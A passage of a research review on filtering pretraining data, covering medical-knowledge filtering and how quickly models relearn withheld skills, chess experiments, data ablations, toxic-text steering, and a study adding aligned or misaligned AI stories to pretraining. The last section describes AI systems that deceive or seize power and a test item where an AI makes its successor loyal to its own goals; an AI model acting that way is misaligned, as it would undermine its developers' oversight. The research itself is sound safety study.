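Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. To get labelled examples, the researchers used a feature dictionary like those described earlier for comparing checkpoints. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They then trained a small model that reads text in both directions on these examples, and used it to label the whole corpus.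 In models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens worsened the prediction of medical text as much as filtering documents did, but worsened the prediction of biology text less.

They measure a filter's strength as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with 100 units of computation predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one unit, the slowdown is 100. The slowdown grew with model size, and for the largest models it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The 7,000 is probably a rough estimate. Under the training recipe they followed, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so their largest model would have used only about 900 times as much as their smallest. The comparison would then depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one in the series.

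Other tests also showed a large effect. On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not noticeably lower their scores in other subjects. Asked ordinary health questions, the models often wrote confident nonsense, including a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. They could still recognise medical questions. After brief refusal training, models trained with token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and seldom refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

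Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-weight model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to get there as one that had been through unlearning, while a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. But larger models caught up with a smaller share of their pretraining computation, whichever safeguard they had. Filtering therefore seems to become easier to undo as models grow, even though it also becomes more effective. Neither study explains how both can be true, or shows whether a filtered model relearns the missing subject any faster than it would learn something entirely new.

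### Comparing chess models at equal progress

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied these questions using skills they could define exactly. Their main example is chess. A transformer takes the moves of a game as tokens and predicts the next one. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. This happens on about 7% of boards.

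Their method, target thinning, is a form of loss masking. The model reads every move, but training counts only a fraction f of the replies to check. At f = 1 the model trains on all of them, and at f = 0 on none. The score is

probability of legal replies / (probability of legal replies + probability of moves that leave the king under attack)

A model may score low because it has had too little training on replies to check, or because it is still a poor chess model overall. To separate these causes, Marosi and Antal compare models at the same background loss, which is the average error on all the moves they did not thin. Models with equal background loss have made equal progress on the rest of chess, however long each has trained.

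In models with 9.7 million weights, keeping only 10% of the replies delayed the skill, so that background loss had to fall 0.40 nats further before the score reached 0.70. Removing the same number of targets at random caused no delay. Keeping all the replies but counting each a tenth as much had the same effect as keeping 10% of them. The delay hardly changed in models of up to 3 billion weights, so tests on small models predicted it in large ones.

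### Working out the effect of a partial filter

Odds are the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. Marosi and Antal propose that at a given background loss

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where the odds are those of a legal reply against a move that leaves the king under attack. Suppose the odds are 9 for a model trained on every reply and 1 for a model trained on none. With a tenth of the replies they are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, which is a probability of 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64, compared with 0.90 for full training.

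| Share of replies kept | Odds of a legal reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.90 |

To see the reasoning behind the formula, suppose that training on the rest of the games adds one unit of support for legal replies and one for illegal ones. Replies to check are always legal, so training on all of them adds eight units for legal replies and none for illegal ones. This raises the probability of a legal reply from 50% to 90%. Training on only a tenth of them adds 0.8 units, which makes the odds 1.8 to 1 and the probability about 64%. A filter that misses a tenth of its target therefore leaves much more than a tenth of the skill, and in this example more than a third of the difference in probability.

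To test the relation, the researchers trained one model on every reply and one on none. They then used these two models to predict the results for models trained on some of the replies, without fitting anything to those results. They measured the errors in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. The drop in odds from 9 to 1.8 is 1.61 logits. They ran the same test on other skills: the board game Othello, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets, and verb agreement in web text.

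| Skill | Error with nothing fitted | Error with two numbers fitted at each background loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: replying to check | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Web text: verb agreement | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Othello: playing the only legal move | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Molecules: closing a branch | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Othello: passing when no move is possible | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Molecules: closing a ring | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Brackets: closing a nearby bracket | 1.71 | 0.39 |

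An error of 0.8 logits means the predicted odds are wrong by a factor of about 2, and an error of 1.71 logits means they are wrong by a factor of more than 5. Without fitting, the relation is accurate for chess and poor for several other skills. The fitted version does better everywhere, but it is a much easier test to pass because it has two adjustable numbers at every background loss. Even the chess result depends on using one average figure for what the rest of the games contribute. When Marosi and Antal used the odds from each board position separately, the error rose to 0.20 logits.

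The relation also held for a 7-billion-weight language model trained with 30% of the targets stating a country's capital kept. The error was 0.14 logits, smaller than the difference between two seeds. The researchers tested only that fraction.

### What a model learns without ever seeing a check

With target thinning, the model still reads replies to check and may learn from them indirectly. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models only on games without any check, which make up about 9% of the collection. They then tested these models on the first check in held-out games.

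When only legal replies were compared, the models gave the top rank to the reply actually played in 65–68% of games. Models trained normally did so in 68–71% of games, and a random choice would do so in 29%. Ranking replies by how common each move is in general gives about 40%. The models had evidently learned most of what makes one reply better than another from ordinary chess.

It had not taught them that they had to reply. They gave only about half of their probability to legal moves, while normal models gave 85–91%. A stricter test used pairs of boards and the same two moves, with one move legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. The smallest model ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for normal models. These models therefore ranked replies almost as well as normal ones only when the choice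 was among legal replies.

Adding examples of one kind of reply to check in chess did not teach a model the other kinds. In a single run, a model was trained on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked. Its probability of making a legal move rose from 0.57 to 0.90 when a knight gave check, but fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, when blocking was the only legal reply.

### The cost of learning the skill later

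Marosi and Antal next returned to models that had read moves made in reply to a check but never trained on them. They began training on these replies at different checkpoints and counted the tokens needed for legal moves to reach a total probability of 0.6. Models restarted from the most advanced checkpoints needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needs to reach that level. The figure is 3.1–7.5% if it includes 50 preparatory steps, which contained no replies to a check.

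A trained network might learn any new rule quickly, so learning this skill quickly doesn't prove that the model was already close to it. As a control, the researchers used a false rule. They shuffled the names of the moves once and applied the same shuffle to every reply to check, so that where the right answer was "king to e2", the model might have to output "rook to a5". The two rules are about equally hard for a new network to learn, but the trained models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the real one.

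At one checkpoint, the model learned the true rule with 0.8% of the tokens a new model needs. The false rule, which served as the control, took 12.7 times as many tokens as the true one, or roughly 10% of what a new model needs. General training had therefore reduced the tokens needed to learn any rule of this kind by a factor of about ten, and the true rule needed about 13 times fewer again. Without the control, all of the saving would have looked like hidden knowledge of chess.

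Restoring what was withheld takes steadily fewer tokens as a model improves. Marosi and Antal measured progress by how far a normally trained model with the same background loss had passed the target level. A chess model whose normally trained counterpart had just reached that level needed about 30% of the tokens a new model needs. For each logit the counterpart was past that level, the number of tokens fell about tenfold in chess and web text and about fourfold for molecules. In the 7-billion-weight models, the figures for restoring the sentences about capitals at three successive checkpoints were 15%, 11% and 1.8% with one seed and 22%, 12% and 1.1% with another. At three earlier checkpoints, the models did not reach the target within the tokens allowed.

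A model also caught up quickly on a whole subject that had been withheld. The researchers filtered out documents about the programming language Rust, leaving 3% of the usual amount, and trained a 7-billion-weight model on the rest. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. When the filtered model was then trained on unfiltered text, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The 2.1% doesn't count the Rust text that had slipped through the filter. Including that text, the filtered model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at that accuracy, so the leaked text may explain much of why it caught up so quickly.

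### Why a stronger filter can be cheaper to undo

In chess, as background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the odds of a legal reply grew fivefold in normally trained models but only 1.5-fold in models that never trained on replies to check. Applied to the example above, these increases would raise the odds from 9 to 45 with full training and from 1 to 1.5 with none, widening the gap from ninefold to 30-fold. Larger models usually reach a lower loss, so the same filter leaves them further behind an unfiltered model of their own size.

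Over the same period, the filtered model learns to track the pieces and to tell good moves from bad. By then it has almost everything the skill requires and lacks only a small correction. Marosi and Antal took the change in weights that restored the skill at one checkpoint of a 64-million-weight model and added it to later checkpoints of the same run, without any further training. The change was only 1.5% of the size of the weights, but it raised the probability of legal moves from between 0.37 and 0.48 to about 0.6. It did not help a model trained from another seed.

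The two trends that Rathi and Radford found don't contradict each other, because the compute slowdown measures the gap and the fine-tuning tests measure the correction. For medicine, this explanation is still only plausible, because Marosi and Antal trained no models on that subject. The number of tokens can also stay constant or rise while their share of pretraining falls, because larger models train on more text. In the chess experiments, though, the number itself fell, from roughly 900,000 tokens in a model with 9.7 million weights to about 270,000 in one with 64 million, at checkpoints of similar age.

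### What this means for filtering as a safeguard

The best argument for filtering is that models can regain an unlearned skill faster than they can learn one they were never trained on. Marosi and Antal used several methods to remove chess models' ability to reply to check. Models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as these models needed to relearn it. One of the methods, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on replies to check. Models unlearned this way recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of ordinary training that included no replies to check, while models that had never trained on the skill barely changed. Plaut's damaged reading network also relearned its words much faster than it had first learned them. For verb agreement, however, filtering's advantage over unlearning was small or absent, perhaps because unlearning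 had removed less of the skill to begin with.

Filtering also takes little compute, and it does little measurable harm to the model's performance on other subjects if the boundary is clear. For a company that keeps its weights private, filtering can be useful even though a model can relearn the missing material with little training. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and restoring the missing material in a second version for trusted users.

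But a filter delays a skill more than it prevents it, and the delay depends on who can get the data. Marosi and Antal point out that the 300 million tokens the biology models withstood were only about 0.055% of their pretraining, whereas their own Rust model trained on up to 13% as much text as in its original training. Even a small leak can weaken a filter. Chess models that had kept 3% of the replies needed only a quarter as much later training as models that had kept none. Real filters will leak because labels are never perfect. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added a few errors to their labels, the slowdown shrank sharply. Filtering more aggressively made up for poor labels but worsened performance on everything else.

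O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. If they are right, it would also be harder to predict the effect of filtering out text about AI, as some researchers have proposed doing to influence how models behave.

A low test score is poor evidence that a filter will last. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill. The score correctly predicted which model would relearn the skill with less training 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The progress of a normally trained model with the same background loss predicted this 85% of the time. To find out how long a filter will last, a developer therefore has to restore some of the missing data to a copy of the model, measure how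 fast it learns, and repeat this for each stronger model.

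## Removing text thought to be poor or harmful

Most filters target broader categories of text than dangerous biology. Developers collect text from billions of web pages and discard much of it as junk, repetition or abuse. They seldom know in advance whether a kind of page will help or harm a model, so they run data ablations, in which they train small models on different versions of the text and keep the version that produces the better-scoring model.

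### A trial that favoured the discarded pages

The company Hugging Face used more than 70 trial models to build FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens. The text came from 96 snapshots of the web made by Common Crawl, a public archive. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe trial models with 1.71 billion weights, usually trained on about 28 billion tokens. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different seeds and different random samples of the text, and compared the versions by their average scores on standard tests.

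The web is full of copied pages, and earlier studies had found that models improve when developers remove them. In one trial, Penedo and colleagues worked from the newest snapshot back to the oldest and dropped any page that closely matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained with all the duplicates.

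To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 10% that had survived and another on the discarded 90%, after removing duplicates within that 90%. The model trained on the discarded text did better. The surviving pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and garbled formatting. These pages had no match in any later snapshot, and perhaps a page that nobody copies or keeps online is more likely to be junk. Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates only within each snapshot. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them matched those trained on RefinedWeb, a strong earlier collection. Comparing only filtered with unfiltered text would have shown that the first method failed, but not that it was keeping the wrong pages.

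### How often a small trial picks the right text

The model a developer finally builds is usually much larger than the trial models, so the trials are useful only if the datasets rank the same at both sizes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. The corpora differed in their sources and in how their makers had filtered them and removed duplicates. The researchers scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the one that was better for small models was also better for the largest.

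The answer was yes for about 80% of pairs when the trial models had 150 million weights, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes, but none did better for the same amount of computation.

Some of the wrong choices probably mattered little, because the two corpora were nearly equal. On most tests, the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across runs that differed only in seed. If one corpus is truly better by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2 points, comparing one run of each would pick the better corpus only 64% of the time. Comparing averages of three runs would do so 73% of the time.

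The choice of test also matters. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, trials could rank the corpora with a hundred-thousandth of the computation the largest models needed. On BoolQ, even the largest models were almost no use for ranking the corpora until well into their own training. Small models fail nearly every programming problem, so their scores on programming tests are almost useless for comparing corpora, just as a lesion cannot lower a score already at its minimum. When Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded the probability that small models gave to the correct program, their choices of corpus went from little better than guessing to about 80% correct. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

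For each model size, they used the same training settings for all corpora. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this common practice is unfair, because each corpus has its own best settings and developers adjust the final model's settings to suit its data. They trained GPT-2 small on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version with more duplicates removed. At one learning rate, the original corpus gave a lower loss and better test scores. At a slightly higher rate, the version with fewer duplicates did better on both. Each result was an average over three seeds. The learning rate also affected whether Elman's network needed to start with simple sentences.

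Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, then

change in test loss ≈ −aη + bη²

where a measures how well the direction of the step suits the test, and b how sharply the test loss curves in that direction. In an invented example, corpus A has a = 3 and b = 10, and corpus B has a = 2 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.125 and B by 0.095, so A looks better. At 0.2, A lowers it by 0.20 and B by 0.32.

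The squared term hardly matters when η is very small, so Wang and colleagues recommend training the trial models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. They ranked 23 versions of training data this way with GPT-2 small, and the rank correlation was above 0.95 with the results from Pythia models of 1 billion weights, whose settings they had tuned separately for each version. They also proved that the method works for a simplified kind of network. However, their main comparison ranks data by the loss on one general collection of text, and at a tiny learning rate the ranking depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles that collection. A developer who cares about something else would need a different test text.

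Trials may also come to require less training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the settings and the first 20% of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. They then took groups of pretraining runs that differed in settings such as learning rate, model size or data, and continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would do best in each group. That run's final loss was close to the best in its group, and this method took at least a third less training than continuing the runs that were ahead at that point. But no method could reliably identify runs that would fail.

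### Noise for one test and not for another

All these methods rank data by a score, so they can identify text as poor only for a particular test. Text counts as noise for a test if replacing it with other text leaves the score unchanged or improves it, but the same text may be essential for another test. One of the filters that Penedo and colleagues tried removes every page containing a curly bracket. It slightly improved scores on HellaSwag, the sentence-ending test. But curly brackets are common in computer code, and HellaSwag doesn't measure how much the filter would harm a model meant to write programs.

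*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured such conflicts using models of 1.5 billion weights. One program rated web pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, which is a common definition of quality. Another rated their toxicity, meaning how insulting, obscene or threatening they were. The researchers removed pages above or below various ratings, trained a model on the rest, and fine-tuned it on questions from several fields. The table shows the percentage change in score compared with a model trained on all the pages.

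| Pages removed | Text kept | Books | Biomedicine | Academic | Average of all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, light filter | 91% | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality, medium filter | 73% | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Lowest quality, heavy filter | 46% | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Highest quality | 73% | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −3.1 |
| Most toxic, heavy filter | 61% | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
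| Least toxic | 92% | +3.8 | +0.7 | +4.9 | +1.7 |

The second and fourth rows are the best comparison because both filters kept the same amount of text. Removing the pages rated lowest helped on average and removing those rated highest did harm, so the ratings measure something useful. The results were reversed on questions about books, even though the program used books as a model of good writing.

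Removing toxic pages made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising it, an ability websites need for moderating comments. It lowered most of the question-answering scores too. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of text may explain this. A comparison with removing pages at random would have helped to settle it. Quality filtering made the models produce more toxic text, perhaps partly because books rated high for both quality and toxicity.

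### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people use a language model straight after pretraining. Developers first turn it into an assistant through later stages of training, called post-training, and may also steer it while it runs. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter should be judged by the result of the whole process. It suggests that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to make polite.

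Li and colleagues' explanation assumes that a model represents each feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in its list of numbers. A model has more features than numbers, so some directions must overlap. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, measured by the absolute value of the cosine. If toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with a feature for medical terms, subtracting one unit of toxicity also subtracts 0.8 units of medical terms.

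The researchers first tested the idea in a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four numbers. The average entanglement could not be lower than 0.43, even with the features' directions spread as evenly as possible. A group of features that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it. They ran each version with ten seeds.

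Next, Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion weights on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training text, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. They trained two models with different random seeds for each proportion. With 25% toxic text, simple classifiers that read the output of single attention heads became slightly better at detecting toxicity, and more heads yielded very accurate classifiers.

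The researchers steered a model by shifting the output of 30 heads away from toxicity as it wrote. They used an automatic rater to score its continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (highly toxic). They used the model's loss on ordinary web text to measure how much the steering damaged it.

| Training text and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
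|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic before steering but less toxic after it. The fairest comparisons are between models with a similar loss. With weak steering, training on toxic text lowered the toxicity score from 36.3 to 16.3 on the first set of prompts, but only from 24.8 to 20.1 on the second. At a loss of just under 2.9, it still helped on the first set but no longer on the second. The lowest scores came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by almost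 half.

Post-training gave mixed results. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on example answers, the model trained on 10% toxic text had a ToxiGen score of 37.6, only slightly below the clean model's 39.3. After they also trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, the gap was larger, at 27.5 compared with 38.9. They then attacked the steered models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on toxic text and 46% of the time against the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

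The evidence doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that their work definitively answers whether to filter toxic text. The best proportion of toxic text was about 10%, and with more than that the steered models became more toxic again. The researchers expect this figure to differ for other models, and theirs were small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens. The study also had no control in which the added text came from a polite forum, so some of the benefit could come from having more text, or more conversation, rather than from the toxicity. Anyone who runs the model without steering gets the more toxic version, which matters if the developer publishes the weights.

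### Text about AI

Pretraining text also includes novels, news articles and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will learn to expect AI assistants to behave this way and then do so itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Their baseline started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for the study of dual-use biology.

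For a second model, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI, or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". The filter removed about 9% of the documents, so they repeated some of the rest to fill the gap. The other two models trained on unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's artificial documents described AI systems that behaved in a misaligned way, meaning against the interests or instructions of people. The other's described AI systems that faced similar situations and chose the aligned action.

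The test has 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. Tice and colleagues had other language models write thousands of artificial documents for each article question, but none for the textbook questions, so they could check whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

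| Text about AI in pretraining | Articles | Textbook | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked almost as well on the textbook questions as on the other set. Training on the misaligned examples made no difference to the textbook score before post-training. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the baseline on both sets. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation that Li and colleagues gave for toxicity, which is that post-training can more easily correct behaviour the model already represents well.

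Their own experiments on timing make this explanation less convincing. They added the same kinds of document at two later points, using about a tenth as many tokens. The table gives the results for the article questions before and after post-training.

| When the examples were added | Misaligned examples | Aligned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 51%, then 27% | 9%, then 13% |
| Only in the last 9% | 67%, then 45% | 6%, then 24% |
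| In a short extra stage at the end | 74%, then 46% | 1%, then 15% |

Models given the misaligned examples late were still worse than the baseline after post-training, so exposure to bad examples doesn't reliably make a model easier to correct. Perhaps the exposure has to come early enough for the model to represent the behaviour without adopting it, but Tice and colleagues did not test this. They also have no explanation for why the model that had these examples throughout became less misaligned early in the last stage of pretraining, while it was still training on them at the same rate.

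### What the two-choice questions can show

A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The baseline's 45% could therefore mean that it hardly understood the questions, and the rise to 51% is weak evidence of a harmful tendency. The late examples provide better evidence, because 67% and 74% are well above chance. The filtered model's 31% is harder to interpret. The filter appeared to help on this test but to do harm on a separate personality test, where the model scored higher than the baseline on traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think the model had little idea how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved closer to random.

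Another objection is that the artificial documents came from the test questions. Results on the textbook questions partly counter this, since the aligned examples lowered that score from 40% to 6%. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and they cover similar dangers. The two kinds of artificial document also serve as controls for each other, because they were similar in number, style and subject. The gap between 51% and 9% must therefore come largely from what the AI systems in the documents chose to do.

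The benefit may still be limited to situations like those in the documents. Tice and colleagues also tried adding stories with kind and loyal AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but these worked much less well. The researchers suggest that too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or that the models could not apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes decisions. The original documents may also have worked mainly because they were so close to the test.

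The researchers trained only one model for each condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Their error bars show variation across prompt wordings, not across seeds. They cite van der Wal and colleagues as evidence that training is stable across seeds, but that study also found two failed runs in fifty. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9% that appears at three points in training. It could explain the 4-point advantage that the filtered model kept after post-training, and possibly the surprising recovery of the model trained on misaligned examples.

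Models trained with the aligned examples also scored lower on seven tests of general ability, averaging 45% to 47% accuracy compared with 49% for the baseline. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 66% to 55% when the examples were included throughout pretraining. Some of this decline may be due to chance.

Choosing between two letters is also very different from using tools and working for hours, as some AI systems do, and Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak to be tested on such work. They did check how well the effect survives further training. After fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of harmless programming and multiple-choice questions, the models scored roughly the same as they had after post-training. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips made all four models give harmful answers on unrelated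 subjects. The model trained with aligned examples was no more resistant than the others.
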